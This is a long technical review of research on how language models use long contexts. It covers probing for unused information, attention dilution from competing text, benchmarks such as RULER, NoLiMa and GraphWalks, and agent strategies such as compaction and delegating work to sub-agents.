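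The same idea has been applied to written reasoning. Each step cites passages, and a second model judges how well they support the step before and after they are redacted. A step fails if redaction changes the judgment too little to justify the confidence claimed. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, answers that passed were right 83.3% of the time, compared with 61.5% for the rest. Only 21.1% of answers passed, so failing the test is a poor reason to reject an answer. The test also measures what persuades the second model, which may not be what the first model relied on.

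### Restating the fact

Repeating a fact closer to the question might help a model that has lost track of it. Karim and colleagues restated the correct pairing every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400. On the task that asks for a key's first value, it went from 0% to 76.3%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct stayed near zero on that task with 2,048 tokens of filler, apparently because it had stopped producing any candidates.

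The result of 399 out of 400 shows that the model can use a recent copy of the fact. It doesn't show that the model still had the original copy in its final state, and the published probe results stop at 512 tokens. The restatements also make the model more likely to choose the right value over the wrong one, which is repeated 12 times. And the researchers knew which fact the question would ask about, but someone preparing a real prompt often doesn't.

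Karim and colleagues explain the improvement by distance. They model the text as a chain in which each token passes information to the next and some is lost at every step:

I(V; H_k) ≤ α₁ × α₂ × … × α_k × I(V; S₀)

V is the right value, S₀ is the state just after the model reads the evidence, and H_k is the state k tokens later. Each α is the largest share of information that can survive one step. If every α were 0.999, at most 36% of the information would survive 1,024 tokens, and a restatement would reset the token count to zero.

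This describes an LSTM well, because an LSTM carries everything forward in one running summary. With attention, the last position can draw directly on the position of the evidence, however much filler lies between them, so the information doesn't have to pass through the chain. The inequality still holds if each state in the chain includes everything the model has stored for earlier tokens. But then no information has to be lost between states, so every α can be 1 and the formula predicts no decline.

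The results don't look like steady decay either. With filler that repeats the wrong value, Qwen2.5-3B was right 99.9% of the time at 128 tokens, 10.7% at 256 and 0.3% at 512. If the first 128 tokens barely lowered accuracy, a constant rate of loss would mean that the next 128 barely lowered it too. The instruction-trained version of Gemma-2-2B still scored 99.8% at 1,024 tokens.

Results from a more natural task, answering questions about a set of notes, also suggest that restating a fact does more than shorten the distance. With no filler, Gemma-2-9B was right 33% of the time and declined to answer 49% of the time. Restating the fact raised its accuracy to 100%. Without restatement, its accuracy rose with distance, reaching 82% at 2,048 tokens.

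Restating could also help just by repeating the format of an answer. Karim and colleagues designed controls for this, with irrelevant or wrong restatements, but did not report the results. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) includes a similar control. The researchers used a probe to read the pairing from a model's internal state and wrote it into the prompt before the question. Accuracy rose by 20.5 percentage points on average across six models. Writing in a random pairing in the same format lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, so the format alone does not explain the gain. The restated pairing also came from the model's own state, not from a researcher who already knew the answer.

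### Does readable mean usable?

Ravulapalli and colleagues also compared their probes with a stricter baseline. Their prompts contain eight pairings, so a random guess among the values present would be right 12.5% of the time. Across 14 models with enough errors to measure, the probes recovered the right value on about 32% of errors. For Qwen2.5-3B, they recovered it on 21.8%, far below the 73.9% from Karim and colleagues' easier two-value task.

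To check that the probes weren't just detecting words, they kept the pairings fixed and changed only which one the question asked about. The probes' readings followed the question at rates well above chance in most models. (This check covered all trials, not only the ones that models got wrong.)

They then tested whether the information could change the answer. They pushed the model's internal state away from the average state for its own answer and towards the average state for the probe's answer whenever the two disagreed. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 points on average. It rose by 43 points in Pythia-1.4B but by less than one point in Qwen2.5-14B, which was already right 89% of the time. A push of the same size in a random direction corrected only 2–18% of errors. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even a push towards the known right answer corrected only 18% of errors, so information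 that a probe can read isn't always easy to turn into a correct answer.

These experiments show that researchers can use what a probe finds, but not that the model was failing to pass it on. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give an example of the difference in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Suppose the right answer is equally likely to be A or B. The model always gives A a logit of 0, and it gives B a logit of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right, so it always ranks A first. A probe of the internal state could identify the right answer every time the model gets it wrong, but so could anyone who looked at B's logit. The information reached the output scores and was lost only when the software picked the highest one.

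Whether this model used its context depends on the measure. By Karim and colleagues' definition, its used information is zero, because its top choice never changes. But B's probability is 0.27 when B is right and 0.12 when it isn't. That is a difference of 0.81 nats in log-likelihood, and leave-one-out scoring would detect a change like that. If the software sampled answers instead of always taking the top one, B would appear more than twice as often when B was right.

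Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether real errors are of this kind by training one decoder on Pythia-1.4B's final internal state and another on its logits. On 193 errors, the final-state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the logit decoder 18.1%, with no detectable difference in log loss. They found no sign that information had been lost between the final state and the logits. However, both scores are close to the 16.7% expected from guessing among the six values in each prompt. The test prompts used new wording, and with only 20 training examples per value, the decoders may not have learned enough to reveal a difference.

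A probe may also detect something simpler than the answer. In a task where items are moved around between boxes, probes recovered the initial contents stated in the prompt with 54–87% accuracy, but the contents after the moves with at most 29%.

Most of this evidence comes from tests of models with at most 14 billion parameters, using single-token answers and filler designed to cause errors. It shows that a network can contain readable information about the right answer while giving a different one. How often this happens when a strong model reads an ordinary document is still unclear. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in *Legible Failures*, was right 97.9% of the time on the main task, which left about four errors in each test of 200 questions, too few to study. Models can also fail on longer tasks for other reasons. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*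 (2025), models could recite all the evidence and still not solve the problem.

Coding agents show a similar gap in realistic work. Ravulapalli and Chadha describe 11,583 attempts to fix software. Agents found 68% of the files that needed changes in failed attempts, not far below the 81% in successful ones. In 27% of the failures, the agent opened a file it needed to change and never edited it. The cause may be quite different from the cause of the KEY1 errors, because an agent can read a file correctly and still wrongly conclude that it needs no changes.

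## Why do models use less of a prompt as it grows?

Many of the errors in the previous section occurred in prompts of only a few hundred tokens. In longer prompts, models tend to make more errors and use a smaller fraction of the documents they receive, a decline that the "width elasticity" of −0.68 describes. But long prompts usually differ from short ones in other ways too. The evidence may be farther from the question, more of the other text may resemble the evidence, and the task may be harder. Most of the tests that established the decline changed several of these factors at once, so researchers still disagree about whether length does any harm by itself.

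### Four tests that established the decline

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which answered the question, and varied where that passage appeared in the prompt. Models usually did best when it came first or last. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 88.3% of questions correctly when given only the right passage, and 56.1% when given no passages. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the worst position, it did worse than with none.

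Moving one passage around is a fair test of position because only the order changes. Going from 10 passages to 30 changes more than length. The extra passages were the ones a search system ranked as most relevant among those without the answer, so the longer prompts also contained more plausible distractors. *HELMET* (2024) later found a different pattern of positions in prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with text near the end of the prompt, and they often recalled evidence in the middle more easily than evidence at the start.

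In a simpler task, a model was given up to 300 pairs of random keys and values and had to return the value for one key. With 300 pairs, the 16,000-token version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored only 45.6% when the pair it needed was in the worst position. The score rose to 100% when Liu, Lin and colleagues put the question before the data as well as after it. When the question comes only at the end, the model processes every pair before it receives the key it has to look up. But repeating the question barely helped with the Wikipedia passages.

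*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models at different prompt lengths on 13 tasks, such as finding hidden numbers, following chains of variables and picking out the most common words in a list. It defined a model's effective context length as the longest prompt at which its average score still exceeds 85.6%, Llama2-7B's score at 4,000 tokens. All the models had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half scored above 85.6% at that length.

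The choice of 85.6% matters a great deal. This table applies two other standards to the published scores (128,000 tokens was the longest prompt tested):

| Model | Advertised window | Effective length at 80% | At 85.6% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | at least 128,000 | at least 128,000 | at least 128,000 |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 |
| GLM4 (9B) | 1 million | at least 128,000 | 64,000 | 16,000 |
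| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 128,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 | 32,000 |
| LWM (7B) | 1 million | 4,000 | under 4,000 | under 4,000 |

LWM has the shortest effective length here because its score started lower. Between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, its score fell by only 17 points, while Llama 3.1's fell by 30. Effective context length therefore reflects both a model's general ability and its sensitivity to length. *Context Is What You Need* (Paulsen, 2025) found that it also depends on the type of problem. The paper reports that a few leading models failed with as little as 100 tokens of context, where length is unlikely to be the cause.

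Some RULER tasks also get harder as they get longer. In one word-counting task, longer lists contain more uncommon words for the model to rule out. The errors still show what a model may fall back on when it stops using its prompt. As Hsieh and colleagues added distracting paragraphs, Yi-34B's accuracy on questions about documents approached its accuracy without the documents, and some of its answers were the same in both cases. At 128,000 tokens, over 80% of its output on a word-counting task was copied from the worked example in the prompt.

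In many such tests, the question and the evidence share words, so a model can find the evidence by matching them. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes almost all of this overlap. For example, the question might be which character has been to Helsinki, and the evidence might be that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. *NoLiMa* reports that at 32,000 tokens, 11 models scored less than half of what they had scored on short prompts, and GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

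To answer, a model also has to know that the museum is in Helsinki, so the test requires both recalling stored knowledge and finding a passage that shares no words with the question. The need for stored knowledge can't explain the decline by itself, since the same models did well on short prompts. Other results suggest that the lack of shared words matters a lot. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000. On a question-answering task from RULER, its score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%.

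The name "context rot" for this decline comes from a report by the company Chroma. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, by keeping a question and its evidence fixed while adding text around them. Performance fell as the prompt grew, and it fell faster when the wording of the evidence was less similar to the question. Adding one statement that resembled the evidence but didn't answer the question lowered performance, and adding four lowered it further.

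Hong and colleagues attribute the decline to the length of the input, because they kept the question and the evidence the same. But they wrote the evidence to fit a common theme of the surrounding text, such as writing advice in a collection of essays, so longer prompts probably also contained more passages on that theme. Their own results also suggest that length isn't the whole explanation, since models consistently did better when the sentences of the surrounding text were shuffled, which doesn't change its length.

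They also compared full chat histories of about 113,000 tokens with extracts of about 300 tokens that held only the relevant parts. All the models did much better with the extracts. This test is close to how people use chat assistants, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length, because models given the full histories also had to find the relevant parts and sometimes handle misleading passages.

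### Hiding the added text

Du, Tian and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of length more directly in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, and inserted filler between the information needed to solve each problem and the question. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word. With essays as filler, Llama-3.1-8B still recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU questions exactly at 30,000 tokens, but its accuracy on them was 24.2 points lower than without filler.

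The essays might have distracted the models, so Du, Tian and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Accuracy still fell on every task, by at least 7 points at 30,000 tokens. Then they masked the filler, so that the models could attend only to the text of the short prompt, but left the evidence and the question as far apart as before. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama and Mistral-7B still lost at least 7.9 points on every task, and Llama lost 50 points on two of them.

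Distance doesn't seem to explain all of this. When the researchers put the spaces before the evidence, so that the evidence and the question were next to each other, accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. Larger commercial models mostly coped better with blank spaces. GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 did better on arithmetic with the spaces than without them. (The published figures for Claude are identical on two of the four tasks, which looks like a mistake.)

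### How the evidence loses attention

There is another way that a longer prompt could do harm. An attention head gives every token it can attend to a score, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. This conversion is called softmax. If the evidence has the score s* and the other tokens have scores s_j, the evidence's share of the attention is:

a* = exp(s*) / [exp(s*) + Σ exp(s_j)]

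Every added token increases the softmax denominator and so reduces the evidence's share of attention, an effect known as attention dilution. But the amount a token adds to the denominator grows exponentially with its score. Suppose the evidence is a single token. An unrelated token that scores 10 lower adds exp(−10), or about 0.000045, times as much as the evidence does. A near-copy of the evidence that scores only 0.5 lower adds exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, times as much.

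| What surrounds the evidence | Combined weight, with the evidence as 1 | Evidence's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated tokens | 0.05 | 96% |
| 3 near-copies | 1.82 | 35% |
| 32,000 unrelated tokens | 1.45 | 41% |

Three near-copies take more attention from the evidence than 32,000 unrelated tokens do. The last row also shows that enough unrelated text can, in principle, take most of the attention. The amount needed depends on how much higher the evidence scores than the unrelated tokens. If its lead were 5 instead of 10, just 1,000 unrelated tokens would reduce its share to 13%. This may be why models decline so much faster on NoLiMa, where the evidence has no words in common with the question to raise its score. Modarressi and colleagues also attribute the decline to the difficulty of attending to the right text when there are no words to match.

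*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured these leads in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B. The evidence scored about 7 to 10 higher than repeated filler sentences such as "The sky is blue", but only 2 to 3 higher than passages on the same topic that didn't contain the answer. On average, the related passages scored 5.83 higher than the filler, so one token of a related passage drew about as much attention as 340 tokens of filler (exp(5.83) ≈ 340).

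At that ratio, replacing a tenth of the filler with related passages increases the combined weight of the text competing with the evidence 35-fold. Replacing the rest increases it only about another 10-fold. Accuracy often followed a similar pattern. In one set of questions at 128,000 tokens, the first 10% of related passages accounted for 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total decline in accuracy.

More competitors also make it more likely that one will score very high by chance. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) treats this strongest competitor as a cause of failure separate from dilution. In its model, the lead the evidence needs grows with √log N, where N is the number of competitors. Going from 1,000 to 32,000 competitors therefore raises the required lead by only about 23%.

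### Changing the text but not the length

If the problem is competition for attention, then two prompts of equal length should give very different results depending on what they contain. Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested this on five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained the river sentence and ended by asking for the code. Liu kept the total length and the position of that sentence fixed and changed only the text around it. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, compared with a prompt that contained no filler:

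| Surrounding text | Median loss of log-likelihood (nats) | Effect on the probability of the right code |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.004 | Almost none |
| The same numbers, masked | 1.20 | 3.3 times less probable |
| Other sentences of the form "The secret code of the … is …" | 4.76 | About 117 times less probable |

The second row is a serious problem for the masking experiment. Visible filler had almost no effect, while masking the same filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points. If masking showed the harm done by length, the filler should do at least as much harm when the model can attend to it. Liu argues that masking leaves a long empty gap between positions, which never occurs in training. The damage varies between models, however, and was only 0.1 to 0.4 nats in the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B.

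The third row is harder to interpret because the nouns in the competing sentences came at random from a list of 51, so some sentences gave a different code for the river itself. A 32,000-token prompt contained about 50 such contradictions on average, and nothing marked 4821 as the right code. Even a perfect reader could only divide its probability evenly among the 51 or so codes, for a loss of about 3.9 nats. Most of the 4.76 nats could therefore arise because the question had no clear answer.

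The same is true of shorter prompts. The table compares Qwen2.5-1.5B's loss at 2,048 tokens with the loss from an even split, which is ln(n + 1) for n contradictions:

| Other codes given for the river | Observed loss (nats) | Loss from an even split (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 2.71 | 1.61 |
| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |
| 6 or more | 3.45 | At least 1.95 |

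The first contradiction hurts the model's predictions more than any later one. The observed losses are higher than an even split between two codes would give, but the model need not have overlooked the evidence. It may have had to guess, as a person would after reading two contradictory sentences. If it gives one code a probability of 0.93 and the other 0.07, and the more probable code is right half the time, its average loss is 1.37 nats, the same as the observed figure.

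Sentences about the codes of other things, such as the lake, did little harm. Prompts of up to 2,048 tokens without a contradiction lost only 0.02 to 0.34 nats on average, depending on the model. Liu could not test this in longer prompts, because every competing prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction. So the experiment is stronger evidence that contradictions do harm than that similar text in general does.

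### Does lost attention cause the errors?

Liu also measured how much attention (a*) the river sentence received, using the eight heads in each model that attended to it most in a short prompt. Across 126,473 trials, log(1/a*) explained 35–58% of the variance in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the prompt's length explained 2–8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the sentence's share of attention fell to about 0.35, then rose steeply. This may be why a model can still answer well with a lot of filler in the prompt, then fail abruptly when more is added.

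The comparison is biased against length because all of those trials had between 512 and 2,048 tokens, and a factor that varies only fourfold is unlikely to explain much. In a test of SmolLM2-1.7B that went up to 8,000 tokens, length explained 18% of the variance and attention explained 45%. Much of attention's predictive power also comes from prompts that contain contradictions. In prompts without any, where there was little loss to explain, attention explained only 2–10% of it.

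These correlations also don't establish that lost attention causes the errors. A head that copies a different code for the river has to attend to that code, so low attention to the evidence may be a result of the wrong answer rather than its cause. Liu did not test whether changing the attention would improve the answers.

Other researchers have changed how models compute attention, with mixed results. Gao and colleagues made the softmax sharper, which should give the evidence a larger share of attention, but accuracy fell. They suspect the model can't handle sharper attention because it wasn't trained with it. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*, a method that uses the question to adjust how the model represents positions raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on NoLiMa from 28.5% to 46.1%. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026)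 also attributes failures in very large collections of documents to the spreading of attention. It studies softmax functions that adapt to the size of the collection and models that attend only to a shortlist of documents.

### Competition without contradiction

Ordinary search results often contain passages that are on the right topic but don't answer the question. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tested such passages in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, keeping prompt length almost constant. Each prompt had one short passage with the answer and 19 without it. In one version, all 19 were the closest matches to the question that a search system could find, and in the other, 15 were poor matches.

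| Passages in the prompt | Phi-2, exact answers | Qwen2.5-1.5B, exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one with the answer | 52.5% | 51.5% |
| With 15 poor matches and 4 close ones | 30.5% | 26.5% |
| With 19 close matches | 24.5% | 22.0% |

Competition clearly matters for Phi-2, but replacing most of the competing passages recovered only 6 of the 28 points it had lost. Qwen recovered 4.5 of 29.5, which could be chance, although more lenient scoring showed a clearer gain. When the passages were 80 words long instead of 50, Qwen's gain in exact answers disappeared. The rest of the loss might come from having more text to read, or from the four close matches that remained. If a few related passages cause most of the loss, as Gao and colleagues found, leaving four in the prompt would hide much of the benefit of removing the others.

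Another experiment by Gao and colleagues fits the attention formula less well. They shortened prompts of 131,000 tokens by removing only related passages in one version and only random ones in the other. Down to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by almost the same amount in both. Removing related passages was clearly better than removing random ones only once almost no related passages were left. If related text had anything like 340 times the weight of random text, removing random passages should have changed accuracy very little, because every related passage was still in the prompt. Either random Wikipedia passages take up much more attention than repeated filler sentences do, or shorter prompts help for some other reason.

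### Finding a fact and reasoning with it

The masking experiment no longer supports the claim that length alone harms retrieval. Visible filler barely affected four of Liu's five models, although three of those four were tested only up to 4,000 tokens. The fifth, OLMo-2-1B, lost 0.57 nats at just 2,048 tokens. The task was also artificial, and the question repeated the wording of the evidence almost exactly. NoLiMa's results suggest that unrelated text would do more harm when the evidence doesn't share words with the question.

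Statements that resemble the evidence can also lower a model's accuracy without contradicting it, if there are enough of them. Yi-34B lost about 40 points at 256,000 tokens when Hsieh and colleagues filled the prompt with numbers that belonged to other keys. The prompt still had only one right answer, so ambiguity does not explain the loss.

The evidence that length affects performance is stronger for reasoning, but the controls are incomplete. Liu repeated the masking experiment on MMLU and again found losses, this time of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 59.1% of the time without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with that text masked and 36.0% with blank spaces. Visible neutral text therefore lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, while spaces, which Du, Tian and colleagues chose as the least distracting filler, lowered it by 23.1. A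 long run of spaces is unusual input, so its effect may not carry over to ordinary text.

Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens. The closest test is the first experiment by Du, Tian and colleagues, in which ordinary essays lowered Llama's accuracy by 24.2 points even though it could still recite nearly every question. The essays didn't offer rival answers, so the kind of competition Liu studied is unlikely to explain the drop, though the essays may have distracted the model in some other way.

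Other studies of harder tasks also find that the content of the added text matters, though length may matter too. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026), models had to process many items in one prompt. Adding neutral text that more than doubled each item's length barely changed their performance, so the number of items probably mattered more than the number of tokens. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compared five models' scores on reasoning problems placed in the middle of a prompt with their scores on the same problems at the end. With 8,000 tokens of unrelated prose as filler, the scores differed by at most 4 points. With 32,000 tokens of this prose, one Qwen model scored 29 points lower in the middle. When the filler consisted of similar unanswered questions, all five models scored lower in the middle, by up to 90 points.

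If long prompts interfere with reasoning, a model should do better when it first copies out the relevant text and then solves the problem from the copy alone. Du, Tian and colleagues tried this with Mistral-7B on arithmetic problems followed by about 26,000 tokens of essays, and accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. Copying added only 5.6 points when there were no essays, so most of the gain came from removing them. Because the copy left out the essays entirely, the experiment can't separate the effect of their length from the effect of their content. The method also depends on the model finding the right text, and on two RULER tasks that required searching through documents, GPT-4o improved by at most about 4 points.

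## How much of a long window do current models use, and how much do they need?

The strongest models of late 2026 accept about a million tokens at once. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, according to its TrustList directory entry, *GPT-6.2 Astra*. If a request has more than 272,000 input tokens, the price doubles for all of them, so 272,000 tokens cost about $2.18 and 300,000 cost $4.80. Whether long prompts are worth the price depends on how well models work with so much text and how much of it their tasks need.

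### Finding one sentence and combining many

Strong models can now find a few hidden facts in a very long document, but they still have trouble drawing a conclusion from all of it. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, gave GPT-5.4 whole documents of 10,000 to 320,000 tokens. On RULER, which consists mostly of retrieval tasks, it scored 0.954 at both the shortest and the longest length. Its score fell from 0.718 to 0.479 on OOLONG-synth, which asks questions about a whole collection of short items from ten classification datasets, such as how many items belong to a certain category. The model has to classify the items itself and keep a tally.

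Small errors add up in a task like this. A model that classifies each item correctly 99% of the time will classify 100 items without a mistake only 37% of the time. Some mistakes cancel out in a count, so the answer may still be right or nearly right. The number of items also grows 32-fold as the document gets longer. A person would make more mistakes with that many more items to count too, so the fall to 0.479 doesn't isolate the effect of length.

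Two other tests that developers often report, MRCR and GraphWalks, also require more than finding one sentence. In MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution), the model reads a long conversation in which a user asks for the same kind of text several times, such as eight poems about tapirs. It must then reproduce a specific one, such as the third. The other poems act as competing statements, and the model must also keep track of their order. GraphWalks fills the prompt with a list of one-way links between points with meaningless names. In the "parents" version, the model lists every point that links to a given one. In the BFS (breadth-first search) version, it lists every point a certain number of steps away, so each search depends on the results of the one before.

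The site Agentpedia reproduces Anthropic's GraphWalks results for Claude Mythos 5, a model from June 2026. With a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the parents version and 79.4 on BFS. On both, 100 means a complete list with no wrong entries. The prompts were about equally long, so length alone can't explain the difference. Mythos 5 can evidently search a million tokens for every line that mentions a certain point, but it has more trouble when each search depends on the last. Its BFS score was higher at 256,000 tokens (91.1), so length, or the larger graph that comes with it, also matters.

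These scores have risen from model to model. A commenter on Hacker News, in the thread *System Card*, lists results on the million-token BFS test of 68.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, 74.3 for Mythos Preview and 79.4 for Mythos 5. Anthropic has since released two newer versions, which may well do better. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page compares the latest one with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, among others, on 14 benchmarks of work such as coding, research and computer use. None of the 14 is a test of long-context retrieval or counting. (The page is a selection, so this doesn't mean that Anthropic has stopped running such tests.)

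Real documents are harder to score than lists of links because it isn't obvious how much of a document a question depends on. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels each of its 25 tasks in advance as "partial" or "full". A partial task, such as putting the events of a certain paragraph in order, depends on one place in the text. A full task, such as reconstructing the timeline of the whole document or finding every spelling mistake, depends on places far apart. The 1,500 questions use English and Chinese documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens.

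Chen and colleagues tested 46 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that effective context lengths were usually shorter than advertised. Training for long contexts helped more than adding parameters. Reasoning in writing helped mainly the models trained to do it. The benchmark has only ten questions per task at each length, so it is better for comparing broad groups of tasks than for finding the length at which a model fails at a particular task.

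### Doing long tasks in a short context

A model that scores 79.4 on a million-token graph may rarely need that ability in practice. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, tested how much context long tasks need by taking most of it away. They used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as agents on six sets of tasks, including repairing software, searching Wikipedia and serving simulated customers. An agent's context normally keeps growing because the harness (the program that connects the model to its tools) adds every action and its result. Belcak and colleagues used compaction instead. Whenever the conversation reached a set length, the model summarized its progress, and the harness started a new conversation containing only the task and the summary.

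The tests covered 22 combinations of benchmark and history limit, with limits from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens. Opus 4.5 scored between 3.7 points lower and 5.6 points higher than with the full history, and GPT-5.6 Sol between 3.3 points lower and 4.4 points higher. Each model lost more than 2 points in at most five of the 22 combinations.

However, many of these tasks were not long. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, the median full-history run of GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 18,000 tokens. The model's best result with compaction was 88.8%, against 84.4% with the full history. But it was supposed to compact only at 36,000 tokens, which most of its runs probably never reached. The 88.8% was also the best result from four settings, so some of the gain is probably chance.

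A stricter version is more convincing because it affects every run. Here the model takes a single action, updates its summary and starts again:

| Model and benchmark | Score with full history | Score with one action per context | Median peak context, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Verified | 70.0% | 70.2% | 32,000 → 8,000 |
| Opus 4.5, Terminal-Bench | 47.2% | 51.8% | 27,000 → 9,000 |
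| GPT-5.6 Sol, SWE-bench Verified | 84.4% | 82.4% | 18,000 → 7,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terminal-Bench | 87.6% | 84.3% | 17,000 → 8,000 |

GPT-5.6 Sol loses very little when its prompt contains at most one of its own actions. It completes ten fewer of the 500 software repairs and three fewer of the 89 command-line tasks.

Belcak and colleagues also tested questions about long documents. In the short-context condition, they stored the documents as files, and the agent read parts of them with ordinary command-line tools. Opus 4.5 scored between 0.4 points lower and 40.0 points higher in this condition than with the whole text in the prompt, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.0 to 30.9 points higher.

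The largest gains are hard to interpret because the agent had tools as well as a shorter context. Some tests involve finding the most common words in a text, which a short command can count without error. Others used texts of 500,000 tokens or more. Opus 4.5's window holds 200,000, so the condition meant to supply the whole text could not have done so in a single prompt. The amount the agents read is more informative. On two sets of questions about real documents, the total length of Opus 4.5's conversations stayed in roughly the same range even as the documents got longer, so most of those questions apparently needed only a small part of the text.

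Success with a short context is evidence of how much context a task needs, but not of how much the model uses when it has more. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 422 software repairs with its full history and 412 with one action per context. With the shorter context, it may have failed at ten repairs it had completed with the full history, or it may have failed at 60 of those and completed 50 others. In the second case, the old history would have affected the outcome of 110 repairs (apart from random variation between runs), but the two scores would be the same. Measuring use would require something like a leave-one-out test on the old turns of a full history. As in the truncation tests, the removed text still has an influence, here through the summary.

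### Many short contexts for one document

Sandlund trained a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to do OOLONG-synth without a long context, though the task seems to need one because the answer depends on items throughout the document. The model has one tool to read a chosen stretch of the document and another to start a fresh copy of itself and give it part of the job. No copy has more than 8,000 tokens of context. For a count, each copy splits its share of the document between two further copies until the pieces are small enough to read, and then the copies add up the results. When order matters, each copy reads the next stretch, updates a running result and passes it to the next copy.

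| Document length in tokens | GPT-5.4, whole document | Trained small model, 8,000 tokens per copy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.718 | 0.606 | 0.226 |
| 20,000 | 0.666 | 0.540 | 0.225 |
| 40,000 | 0.600 | 0.535 | 0.184 |
| 80,000 | 0.539 | 0.561 | 0.181 |
| 160,000 | 0.556 | 0.464 | 0.191 |
| 320,000 | 0.479 | 0.470 | 0.161 |

Sandlund concludes that the small model matches GPT-5.4, which had a million-token window, once documents exceed 40,000 tokens. The scores are compatible with that but don't establish it. The small model is slightly ahead at 80,000 tokens, clearly behind at 160,000 and almost level at 320,000. There were only 30 questions at each length, so the gap at 160,000 is about three questions. The small model catches up mostly because GPT-5.4 gets worse. The small model's own score also falls, so short contexts didn't prevent the decline. Sandlund attributes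 it to errors that accumulate as copies classify items and merge their results, and to documents far longer than the 14,000 tokens the model had trained on.

The 8,000-token limit also applies to each copy rather than to the whole system. Reading a document of 320,000 tokens takes at least 40 copies, and more in practice, because instructions take up some of the space. This task needs the whole text, but never all at once, whereas Opus 4.5 could answer the document questions after reading a few passages. Someone who looked only at the size of the context would not see the difference.

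Dividing up the work takes skill, and GPT-5.4 and the untrained Qwen model used the tools badly. They sometimes tried to read the whole document in one context and sometimes passed the original question unchanged to a copy. Claude Opus 4.6 created so many copies that a test of 100 questions cost over $300, and its counts were still too high. Training taught the small model how to divide a task, but also gave it practice at similar counting questions. Sandlund didn't test the trained model with the whole document in one prompt, so it is unclear how much of the model's improvement comes from the short contexts.

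### When a shorter context makes things worse

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about shortening an agent's context. Nine models worked through artificial tasks of up to 32 steps, such as tracking several account balances, following a variable as its value changed, or applying a series of edits to a short string. The models ranged from one with about a billion parameters to DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion, and included commercial ones such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Some runs kept the whole history, others kept only the most recent turns and a record of the current state, and a third group gave the model all the steps in a single prompt.

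At every number of steps, the models did best with the whole history. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the whole history and by 0.50 with the shortened one. When all the steps were in one prompt, the odds fell at a similar rate to the whole history's (0.67 per doubling), but from a lower starting point.

Mittal concludes that models decline because of the number of steps, not the length of the context. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because shortening the history also removed information, and that loss may have hidden any benefit of a shorter text. No version added irrelevant text while keeping the number of steps the same, which is how the studies in the previous section tested length. The result still suggests that cutting old turns can do harm.

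(Mittal's forecasts for well-known benchmarks are best ignored. They rest on a formula in which the chance of success is the reliability of one step, 0.61 on average, raised to the power of the number of steps. For eight steps this gives 0.02, but the published forecast is 0.42.)

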